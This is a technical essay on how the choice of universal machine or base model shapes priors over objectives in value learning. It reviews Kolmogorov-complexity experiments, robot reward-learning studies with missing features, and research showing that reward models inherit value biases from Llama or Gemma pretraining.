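The self-interpreter's 232 bits measure how much it takes to specify the machine, which is the K(U) in Leike's limits for his bad machines. They don't measure the distance between two languages, since the constant for translating a language into itself is zero: one can run the program as it is. Input conventions alone can change the figure. BLC8, a variant that handles bytes instead of single bits, needs a universal machine of 355 bits, although it can compute the same things.

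Tromp also gives an interpreter for Brainfuck, a minimal language with eight one-character commands. Written in BLC8, it takes 829 bits, so any object needs at most 829 more bits in BLC8 than in Brainfuck. The limit on how far the odds between two objectives can move is the sum of this constant and the one for the reverse direction, which Tromp doesn't give because he leaves the reverse interpreter as an exercise.

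Even a limit of 829 bits, just high enough to admit Brainfuck, is loose for a designer who wants to admit only natural machines. BLC8 can interpret itself in 45 bytes, or 360 bits. If the designer trusts BLC8, Leike's formula therefore leaves about 470 bits for a dogmatic machine's policy, its ε and a fixed overhead, which might well be enough for the policy "Always book Northway".

The actual difference for a given object may be much smaller than an interpreter's length, but it can be substantial even for very simple objects. A 55-bit program in Tromp's lambda calculus language prints 65,536 ones, while the file compressors gzip and bzip2 compress the same output to 344 and 352 bits. The compressors' results are close to each other, but both are nearly 300 bits longer than the lambda calculus program. The invariance theorem doesn't cover the compressors because they aren't universal machines.

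### Running every small machine

Another way to compare machines is to run all the small ones and count how often they print each string. Delahaye and Zenil (2011), in *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings*, did this for Turing machines with four internal states and two symbols. They started each machine on a blank tape and recorded the output if it halted. It is a theorem that, up to a constant, a string's complexity is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability under random programs. They estimated that probability by the string's share of all outputs.

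*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) extended the count to five states. The paper used symmetries to cut the number of machines to about 9.7 trillion and stopped each run after 500 steps. *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity* (Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernandez-Quiroz, 2024) applied the method to IMP2, a small programming language with loops, conditions and arithmetic.

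| Study | Programs covered | Different strings printed | Includes every string up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delahaye and Zenil | 11.0 billion four-state machines | 1,832 | 8 bits |
| Soler-Toscano and colleagues | 26.6 trillion five-state machines | 99,608 | 11 bits |
| Leyva-Acosta and colleagues | 2.2 trillion IMP2 programs of up to 40 bits | 145 | 6 bits |

The four-state and five-state results agree closely. The four-state frequencies account for 99.23 per cent of the variation in the five-state ones, and the rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, is 0.93. This agreement shows that the method is stable as the machines grow. It gives little information about the effect of changing the language, because both sets use the same design, and any four-state machine is also a five-state machine with one state unused.

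An earlier paper, *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007), compared different designs. It reports a strong correlation for four-bit strings between Turing machines and cellular automata, which update a row of cells according to each cell's neighbours. There are only sixteen such strings, and reversing a string or swapping its zeros and ones should not change how simple it is under either design, so the comparison is between only six groups of strings.

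Zenil and Delahaye (2009), in *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*, compared Turing machines and cellular automata with Post tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and append others to the end. They sampled 2,000 systems of each kind, ran the Turing machines and cellular automata for 100 steps, and cut the outputs into pieces of four to seven bits. They found correlations among the outputs of the three kinds, and with data from images, DNA and a hard drive.

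*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) conjectures that Turing machines and cellular automata converge on the same distribution as they grow. A tailor-made machine with a sufficiently different distribution would then count as unnatural. This would give designers an empirical test for machines like Müller's U_bad, but the result would depend on which machine designs the researchers chose to compare.

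IMP2 is a harder test, and the agreement largely disappears. Leyva-Acosta and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.85 with small Turing machines overall, but none among strings of equal length. Length alone can produce a correlation that high. In the five-state results, the 126 strings of one to six bits appear strictly in order of length. Two lists that ranked these strings from shortest to longest, with random order within each length, would also have an expected rank correlation of 0.85.

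Leyva-Acosta and colleagues suggest that some languages may need many more programs before they converge. They also found that, within IMP2, a string's frequency correlates well with the length of the shortest program that prints it. The method therefore seems to measure something real about IMP2, but this doesn't show that the measurement transfers to other languages.

The way IMP2 numbers its programs may partly explain this. A program's code contains its position in a list of all programs, and combining two parts produces a position with roughly twice as many bits as the longer part's position. In the paper's example, the position of a loop that multiplies numbers together takes 147 bits to encode. Putting two simple assignments in front of the loop, one at a time, yields a program that computes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Its position is 90 digits long and takes nearly 600 bits to encode, so the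 numbering alone makes two short lines add about 450 bits.

These experiments could in principle include some objectives. For example, an eleven-bit string can represent Ana's objective by marking each of eleven journeys with a one if she finds it acceptable and a zero if she doesn't. Swapping the zeros and ones gives the opposite objective. But the researchers made each string and its swapped version equally frequent, either by running every Turing machine on a tape of zeros and again on a tape of ones, or by filling in the second set of results by symmetry. The results therefore can't show a higher frequency for Ana's objective than for its opposite.

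The programs are also far too short to contain a reference to people. Specifying one five-state machine takes about 45 bits, less than a fifth of the length of Tromp's universal machine. Searching much longer programs is impractical. The IMP2 run took 51.7 hours on a desktop computer, and each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs, so extending the search from 40 bits to 60 would take the same computer about 6,000 years.

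### Networks trained on one universal machine

Neural networks can be used to study longer outputs without running every program. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs for BrainPhoque, a variant of Brainfuck, and trained networks to predict the programs' output one symbol at a time. Each program could run for 1,000 steps and print up to 256 symbols. They trained each network on 64 million sequences, aiming for it to learn the machine's universal prior from examples.

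Larger networks predicted better, and all the designs beat a rough benchmark computed from the programs that generated the sequences. The networks' errors grew with the length of the underlying program, as expected of a learner that favours short programs. When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the networks on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, the transformers (the type of network behind chatbots) showed a small gain in accuracy.

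This is evidence that a network can learn useful patterns from a universal machine's output. It doesn't measure how much the choice of machine matters, since that would require training similar networks on the output of different universal machines and comparing their forecasts. Grau-Moya and colleagues also say that their results can't guarantee that the networks imitate a universal predictor.

Their theory is more informative about the choice of machine. They prove that, under mild conditions, changing the probabilities used to sample programs is equivalent to switching to another universal machine. They made such a change to avoid wasting time on dull programs, and it raised the yield of "interesting" ones by a factor of 137. As a group, the interesting programs therefore gain about seven bits of weight. A shift of that size could reverse the three-bit lead in Armstrong and Mindermann's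 poker hand.

Young presents his average over universal machines as the ideal way to learn from such data. He concedes that it is as uncomputable as Solomonoff's original method, and he doesn't measure how different machines compare.

### A missing word can cost more than an interpreter

Suppose two designers use Tromp's language, and each adds one built-in function. The first adds "approval", which returns how much Ana approves of an outcome. The second adds "welfare", which returns how good the outcome is for her. Calling a built-in function takes the same few bits in either language. Defining welfare in the first language takes a further 5,000 bits, and defining approval in the second takes a further 3,000.

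The first language favours the objective "maximise approval" over "maximise welfare" by 5,000 bits, while the second favours "maximise welfare" by 3,000. The languages differ by only one word, yet switching between them moves the log odds by 8,000 bits, nearly ten times the length of the Brainfuck interpreter.

The invariance theorem still holds, but its constant must be large. An interpreter for the second language, written in the first, has to include a definition of the welfare function. If the interpreter were much shorter than 5,000 bits, it would provide a shorter definition of welfare than the assumed minimum of 5,000 bits. So once designers add words to a language, the size of its core puts no upper limit on the constant.

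The 5,000-bit figure is only an illustration, and nobody has written a program that defines a person's welfare. At eight bits a character, 5,000 bits is about a hundred words of English, and a two-page definition would take about 50,000 bits. Even that might be too low, because a definition in English can rely on the reader knowing what a person is, while a program has to define that concept too or find it in the learner's world model.

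The gap would shrink if one word helped to define the other. Some philosophers hold that what is good for Ana is what she would want if she were fully informed. On a view like that, the first language could define welfare as the approval Ana would give if she knew all the consequences, and only the "if" clause would add length. But that clause may not be short, and someone who rejects the view would need a different definition.

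Leaving both words out doesn't make the language neutral either, because the designer would then have to build approval and welfare from Tromp's three ingredients, and whichever had the shorter definition would have the advantage. A larger vocabulary doesn't always shorten programs, since it saves bits on definitions but may require more bits for each symbol. Tromp's language can specify which numbers are prime in 167 bits, with no built-in functions. A 23-character Haskell program that lists the primes takes 184 bits, even though Haskell has a built-in function for greatest common divisors.

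Grau-Moya and colleagues similarly note that their own machine doesn't necessarily give high probability to tasks that people care about. Language models, by contrast, learn from books, code and conversations that people wrote. The researchers suggest adjusting the distribution over programs to favour tasks relevant to humans. For a value learner, this would give human concepts shorter codes, but it would also favour some of those concepts over others. If approval came up more often than welfare in the text used for the adjustment, it might well get the shorter code.

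### What a preference dataset can offset

Developers train chatbots on datasets in which people compare two replies and pick the better one. The AI company Anthropic released a public one in 2022, with about 170,000 comparisons of how helpful or harmful the replies were. HelpSteer3-Preference, which the chip maker Nvidia released in 2025, has just over 40,000.

A choice between two replies can reduce a learner's uncertainty by at most one bit on average, so the ceilings are about 170,000 and 40,000 bits. A comparison can provide more than one bit of evidence against a single rival objective, but only if the rival predicts the opposite choice and people pick the reply their objective favours at least 78 per cent of the time. If they do so 73.1 per cent of the time, a comparison on which the two objectives favour different replies yields 0.67 bits, and one on which they favour the same reply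 equally strongly yields nothing.

The table shows how often two objectives would have to disagree for each dataset to offset a given deficit. It assumes that the learner knows the planner, all raters share one objective, and their choices are independent and 73.1 per cent reliable. These assumptions make the learner's task easier than it would be in practice, since real raters want different things and near-identical prompts provide much of the same evidence.

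| Deficit of the true objective | Bits | Disagreement needed in 40,000 comparisons | Disagreement needed in 170,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tromp's universal machine | 232 | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Brainfuck interpreter in BLC8 | 829 | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Hundred-word definition | 5,000 | 19% | 4.4% |
| Two-page definition | 50,000 | Impossible | 44% |

The first two rows use measured lengths and assume that the whole length counts against the true objective. Either dataset would offset these lengths if the objectives disagreed on a few per cent of the comparisons. This supports Kolmogorov's optimism about bare machines, at least for objectives that often lead to different choices. The Anthropic dataset could also offset a hundred-word definition under fairly favourable conditions. The smaller dataset could not offset a two-page definition, and the larger one could do so only if the objectives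 disagreed on almost half the comparisons.

The objectives that matter most may disagree much less often than this. If two of them differ only on the care of dying patients, and one prompt in 10,000 concerns such care, the larger dataset would contain about 17 relevant comparisons. Together these would provide about 11 bits, too few to offset even the 123 extra bits that Tromp's machine needed to handle bytes. A company could produce millions more comparisons by asking a language model to choose between replies, but those choices would be evidence about the model's preferences and only indirectly about people's.

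Preference data also can't separate approval from welfare, because a rater who picks a reply is recording approval. The learner can suppose that raters want the replies they approve of, or that they want their own welfare but pick what they approve of even when it is bad for them. Both explanations predict the same choices, so no preference dataset can offset the advantage that a language gives to one of them.

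## Experiments on reward learners with different hypothesis spaces and starting models

No experiment has used a universal prior over objectives, because no computer can calculate one. The closest tests come from robotics and chatbot training. Roboticists have built learners whose candidate objectives leave out something people care about. Chatbot researchers have trained different starting networks on the same preferences and checked whether the results still differ. The starting network in these tests roughly corresponds to the reference machine.

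### A simulated robot with missing features

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a robot that receives orders from a person and decides whether to follow them. In each round the robot has ten possible actions, each described by ten numbers called features. The person's objective is a weighted sum of these features. The person usually orders a good action but sometimes makes a mistake, as modeled by the noisy choice rule common in reward learning. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action its estimate ranks highest.

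With a complete set of features, the robot earned more reward than one that always obeyed, because once it had learned the weights it could ignore the person's mistakes. When Milli and colleagues hid some of the features, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have and could do worse than the obedient one. Adding irrelevant features did far less harm. The robot still beat the obedient one, and its estimates still converged to the truth. Milli and her co-authors, including Russell, therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features.

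When an order depends on a feature missing from the robot's model, the robot treats the order as a mistake and overrules it. More orders can't fix this, just as more data can't recover an objective that was excluded when outcomes were merged.

The robot can at least detect that it is missing features when it receives an order that the features it knows can't explain. Suppose it knows two features, on which three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action the single best, so a robot that assumes its features are complete will never follow an order to take it. Such orders should be rare with ten features and ten actions, but they are common with one feature, because only the actions with the highest and lowest values can be best, and no weight explains an order to take any of the other eight.

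Milli and colleagues turned this into a test. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action after hearing only that order. If too many orders fail this check, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

The test works because this robot has no prior and picks the weights that make the orders most probable. Milli and colleagues show that a robot with a prior may refuse a first order that some weights would justify, because one can construct priors that make those weights very improbable. They don't know of a simple test for such a robot, and a learner with a universal prior would need one. So the simulation closely matches the case of an outcome space that lacks a feature, but it doesn't test a prior based on program length,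 and it uses a formula in place of a real person.

### People teaching a robot arm

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), twelve participants guided a real robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, passing a laptop on the way. The robot's candidate objectives were 19 combinations of weights on three features, including the distances from the table and the laptop. For each candidate, the robot estimated β, a measure of how closely the person's movements followed that objective. A low β for every candidate suggests that the list is incomplete.

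| What participants tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective, with high confidence, from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their bodies | No | No clear objective, with low confidence |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, that the laptop mattered, with high confidence |
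| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Little from one demonstration, the right objective from all 12 |

The third case is the most worrying. Some people who steered the cup away from their bodies happened to steer it away from the laptop too, and the robot became confident in the wrong objective. Other participants passed close to the laptop, so the robot's confidence fell when it considered all 12 demonstrations. If everyone had steered away from the laptop, more demonstrations would have made the robot more confident in the wrong objective.

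In a later part of the study, another 12 people pushed the robot arm to correct it while it moved. Bobu and colleagues compared a robot that learned fully from every push with one that learned less from pushes it couldn't explain using its list of features. They measured regret, the difference between the features of the path the robot took and those of the path participants were supposed to teach it. When people corrected a feature that wasn't on the list, the second robot had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). When the feature was on the list, they found no significant difference (p = 0.9991).

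Participants also reported less unintended learning from the cautious robot. The paper gives a p-value of 0.0046, but the reported F(1,7) = 9.15 corresponds to about 0.02, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. The difference is significant at the usual 5 per cent level either way. However, the cautious robot only avoided learning something false and never learned the missing feature.

Bobu and colleagues warn that their method will struggle with richer sets of objectives, because some candidate may always explain what the person did. A universal prior is the extreme case, since for any finite set of movements, some program gives those movements the highest score, so β might never fall. The only sign of a problem might be that the favoured objective had an unusually long program, and that length depends on the reference machine. The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from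 a wrong planner. In the fourth case, participants lowered the cup gradually, but the robot's model expected them to bring it down to the table immediately, so sensible demonstrations looked like noise.

Bobu's experiment differs from Milli's simulation in an important way, because the robot's records included the person's position, and a program could have used them to calculate the distance to the person's body. The robot missed the objective only because the designers had restricted it to weighted sums of three features. A universal prior over the full records wouldn't impose that limit.

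### Adding a feature or asking about one

Later methods use those fuller records. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020), the person teaches the missing feature directly by guiding the robot from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak. To teach "close to the laptop", for example, the person starts the robot beside the laptop and moves it away. The robot learns the feature from its raw measurements and adds it to the objective. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to teaching a whole objective one feature at a time. It found that the resulting objective generalised better than one a neural network learned straight from the raw measurements.

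*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports a contrary result. Its learner, which maps states directly to rewards, outperformed the feature-teaching method whenever at least one feature was missing, even though the person first gave the feature-teaching method ten extra demonstrations per missing feature. The best way to make up for missing features is therefore unsettled, but all these methods rely on raw measurements that contain the relevant information.

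Even when a feature is on the list, demonstrations may not show whether the person cares about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model the probability of a path τ as proportional to

exp(Σ_i β_i θ_i φ_i(τ)),

where φ_i is a feature, θ_i its weight in the person's objective and β_i the attention the person pays to it. The path depends only on the product β_iθ_i. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop (θ = 0) therefore behaves the same as someone who cares a great deal but isn't paying attention to it (β = 0). This is the ambiguity between planner and objective again, for a single feature. The model has already excluded the reversed planner by assuming that β is never negative.

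To resolve the ambiguity, Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, says it is uncertain about them, and requests new demonstrations with those features in mind. The request raises β without changing θ, provided that people attend to the features the robot mentions. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this method generally recovered the objective faster than asking about random features.

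They also tested the requests on 12 people with a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, the quality of the learned behaviour rose by an average of 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores. It fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it only showed people what it had learned so far. The differences are statistically significant but small. Because the robot always named the correct feature, the results show that people can use a well-aimed request, but they don't show that a robot will find the right one to make. Part of the benefit may also come from the analysis, which gave the new demonstrations extra influence over the named feature.

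*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the same diagnosis to comparisons, using it to build a more informed prior and to choose which comparisons to request. Both methods must be given a list that contains all the relevant features. *Masked IRL* (2025) addresses the opposite problem, irrelevant information, by using spoken-style instructions and a language model to work out which parts of the state a reward network should ignore. It matched or outperformed a network that only received the instructions as an extra input.

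Merker and colleagues likewise used a language model, GPT-5.2, to discard features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. The language model supplies a prior over what people care about. This saves participants from pointless questions, but if the model wrongly discards a feature, the robot will never ask about it.

### The same preferences taught to Llama and Gemma

Chatbot developers also usually start from a language model when they train a reward model, a neural network that scores replies according to what people prefer. The language model has already learned to predict huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and developers train it further on a preference dataset like Anthropic's. They then train a chatbot to produce replies that score highly.

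Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the starting network, or base model, still affects the scores. They used ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2, to score single-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They sorted the words with a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad groups of values. Agency covers individual goals, with words like "freedom" and "success", and communion covers relationships, with words like "love" and "friends".

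The Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring words included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models.

When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever instead of the best, the pattern for agency words reversed. This suggests that the scores reflect what the words mean, and that Llama models don't simply give agency words high scores whatever the question. The evidence is weaker for authority, loyalty and sanctity. Words about these values showed the same differences between the model families for both questions, so those differences may not reflect what the words mean.

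The difference was already present before the networks were trained on preferences. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma language models gave to each word as an answer, and found the same difference in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. They then ranked the 85,517 tokens (words and word fragments) that both models can produce by how much more strongly the instruction-tuned Llama model favoured them than the Gemma one did. "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark.

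This resembles a difference between reference machines. An efficient code spends −log₂ p bits on an answer with probability p, so "Freedom" has a shorter code under Llama and "Love" under Gemma. The same probabilities also act as a prior when developers train the chatbot. In the standard theory, the finished chatbot gives a reply y to a prompt x with a probability proportional to

π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)),

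where π_base is the chatbot's own base model, r is the reward model's score and β now sets how strongly the reward counts. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with π_base as the prior. A starting network can therefore influence the result twice, once through π_base and once through the reward model that supplies r.

The analogy has limits, because π_base is a prior over replies, not objectives. Training a reward model also adjusts a single network step by step, and doesn't assign probabilities to a list of objectives. A difference in how two networks rank words can't be converted into a difference in program length, so these results don't show how large the effect would be for a prior weighted by 2^(−K).

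### Whether more preference data closed the gap

The ten public models came from several developers and differed in more than their base model. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings for both models in each pair. Other researchers trained the models in the last row of the table.

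| Base models | Preference pairs | Difference in agency and communion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma | About 106,000 | Mitigated |
| Llama and Qwen | About 106,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma, with a different training method | More than 630,000 | Remained large |

In the run with 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 training steps, as the Gemma model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama model did the same for "families". But the rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and a gap remained. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs, more than half the size of Anthropic's public dataset. Qwen, Alibaba's model family, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma, and its gap with Llama remained at every quantity of data tested.

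This is good evidence that a starting bias can survive a realistic amount of preference data, but weaker evidence that the bias resists correction. People who compare chatbot replies seldom have to choose between love and freedom, so most pairs may contain little information about which they value more. If so, a Bayesian learner would also keep most of its initial odds. Christian and colleagues varied the source and quantity of the data but not the share that concerned agency or communion. A test with a few thousand pairs about those values would help show whether the bias persists because the networks resist correction or because the data are uninformative.

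They also tested only one-word answers in this part. Their earlier study found similar patterns in longer replies, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to single words.

### Data quality, optimisation and chance

Poor preference data could leave a bias in place, but it can't easily explain why two networks trained on the same data end up different. Christian and colleagues also repeated the experiment with two datasets that didn't overlap, and the choice of dataset made little difference.

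Optimisation is harder to rule out. Identical settings may suit one network better than another. All the models in the controlled experiments used a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged, and training the whole network might have removed more of the bias. The choice of method may also explain the gap that remained after training on 630,000 pairs, because those models used an additional penalty to preserve the base model's ability to write text. Christian and colleagues raise this possibility and say it needs a separate experiment.

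*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) shows that base models also differ in how well they learn. When many of them were trained on the same small dataset, their accuracy varied substantially. A network that learns less from each pair would keep more of its starting bias. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that in financial forecasting, the optimiser acts as a prior that selects among models with equal errors. Some of what looks like the influence of the starting network could therefore come from the training procedure, or from how the two interact.

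Chance could also explain the difference, since training involves random choices, such as the order of the data. Christian and colleagues fixed the random seed, the number that determines these choices, so their controlled runs don't show how much two reward models with the same base would differ by chance. They argue that a fluke wouldn't recur throughout a family. In all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 and a Gemma 2 language model, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with size. The pairings share models, so they amount to fewer than 21 independent tests, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for such a consistent pattern.

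Repeating the runs is a more direct check. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) did this for chatbots' political leanings, running five training sequences on three base models with three seeds each. It found that training directly on preference pairs generally made the results less sensitive to the seed. The results with reinforcement learning were less uniform, possibly because the model learns from answers it samples at random.

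### Models that agree on familiar data and diverge on new inputs

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that had nearly the same accuracy on data like their training data. On new kinds of data, the models disagreed, and they did so substantially more when their base models had started pretraining from different random seeds, even though nobody had chosen those seeds to favour any value. Of these experiments, this is the closest to changing the reference machine alone, because the starting networks differed only in their random seed, not in company, design or training text.

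The reward models also disagreed more when the researchers used them to train a language model. The language model became highly tuned to the particular reward model that trained it, and its replies moved further from the data the reward models had agreed on.

Reward models can differ even when they share a base. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) froze one Gemma network and trained ten scoring layers on top of it with the same preference data. When the ten models scored identical replies from a public benchmark, the variance of their scores ranged from 3 to 14. Some of this variance may be harmless, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. A model that adds five points to every reply to a prompt ranks those replies the same way as one that doesn't. Variation in how the models rank replies would be stronger evidence that they learned different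 preferences.

A good benchmark score also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will perform well in use. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same chatbot. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model was built on a different base model than the chatbot, or had been trained on a different range of prompts.

Researchers can show that policies behave identically, not just that they are similarly accurate. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) found five policies that behaved identically whenever they had five jobs to complete. With six to ten jobs, they behaved differently and had different success rates. A learner with data from only the five-job task would have had to choose among these policies using its prior.

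Repeated training runs don't always diverge much on unfamiliar data. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of classifiers that face changed conditions, such as new hospitals or regions, found that runs varied by an average of 2.6 percentage points on the changed data and 2.0 on familiar data. These averages exclude two datasets where the test on changed data used a small group and was naturally more variable. The runs may have agreed so well because the benchmark trains classifiers on several sets of conditions and selects among them using examples from another set. The equivalent for a reward model would be to train on preference data from many kinds of situations and hold back some unfamiliar ones for choosing between models.
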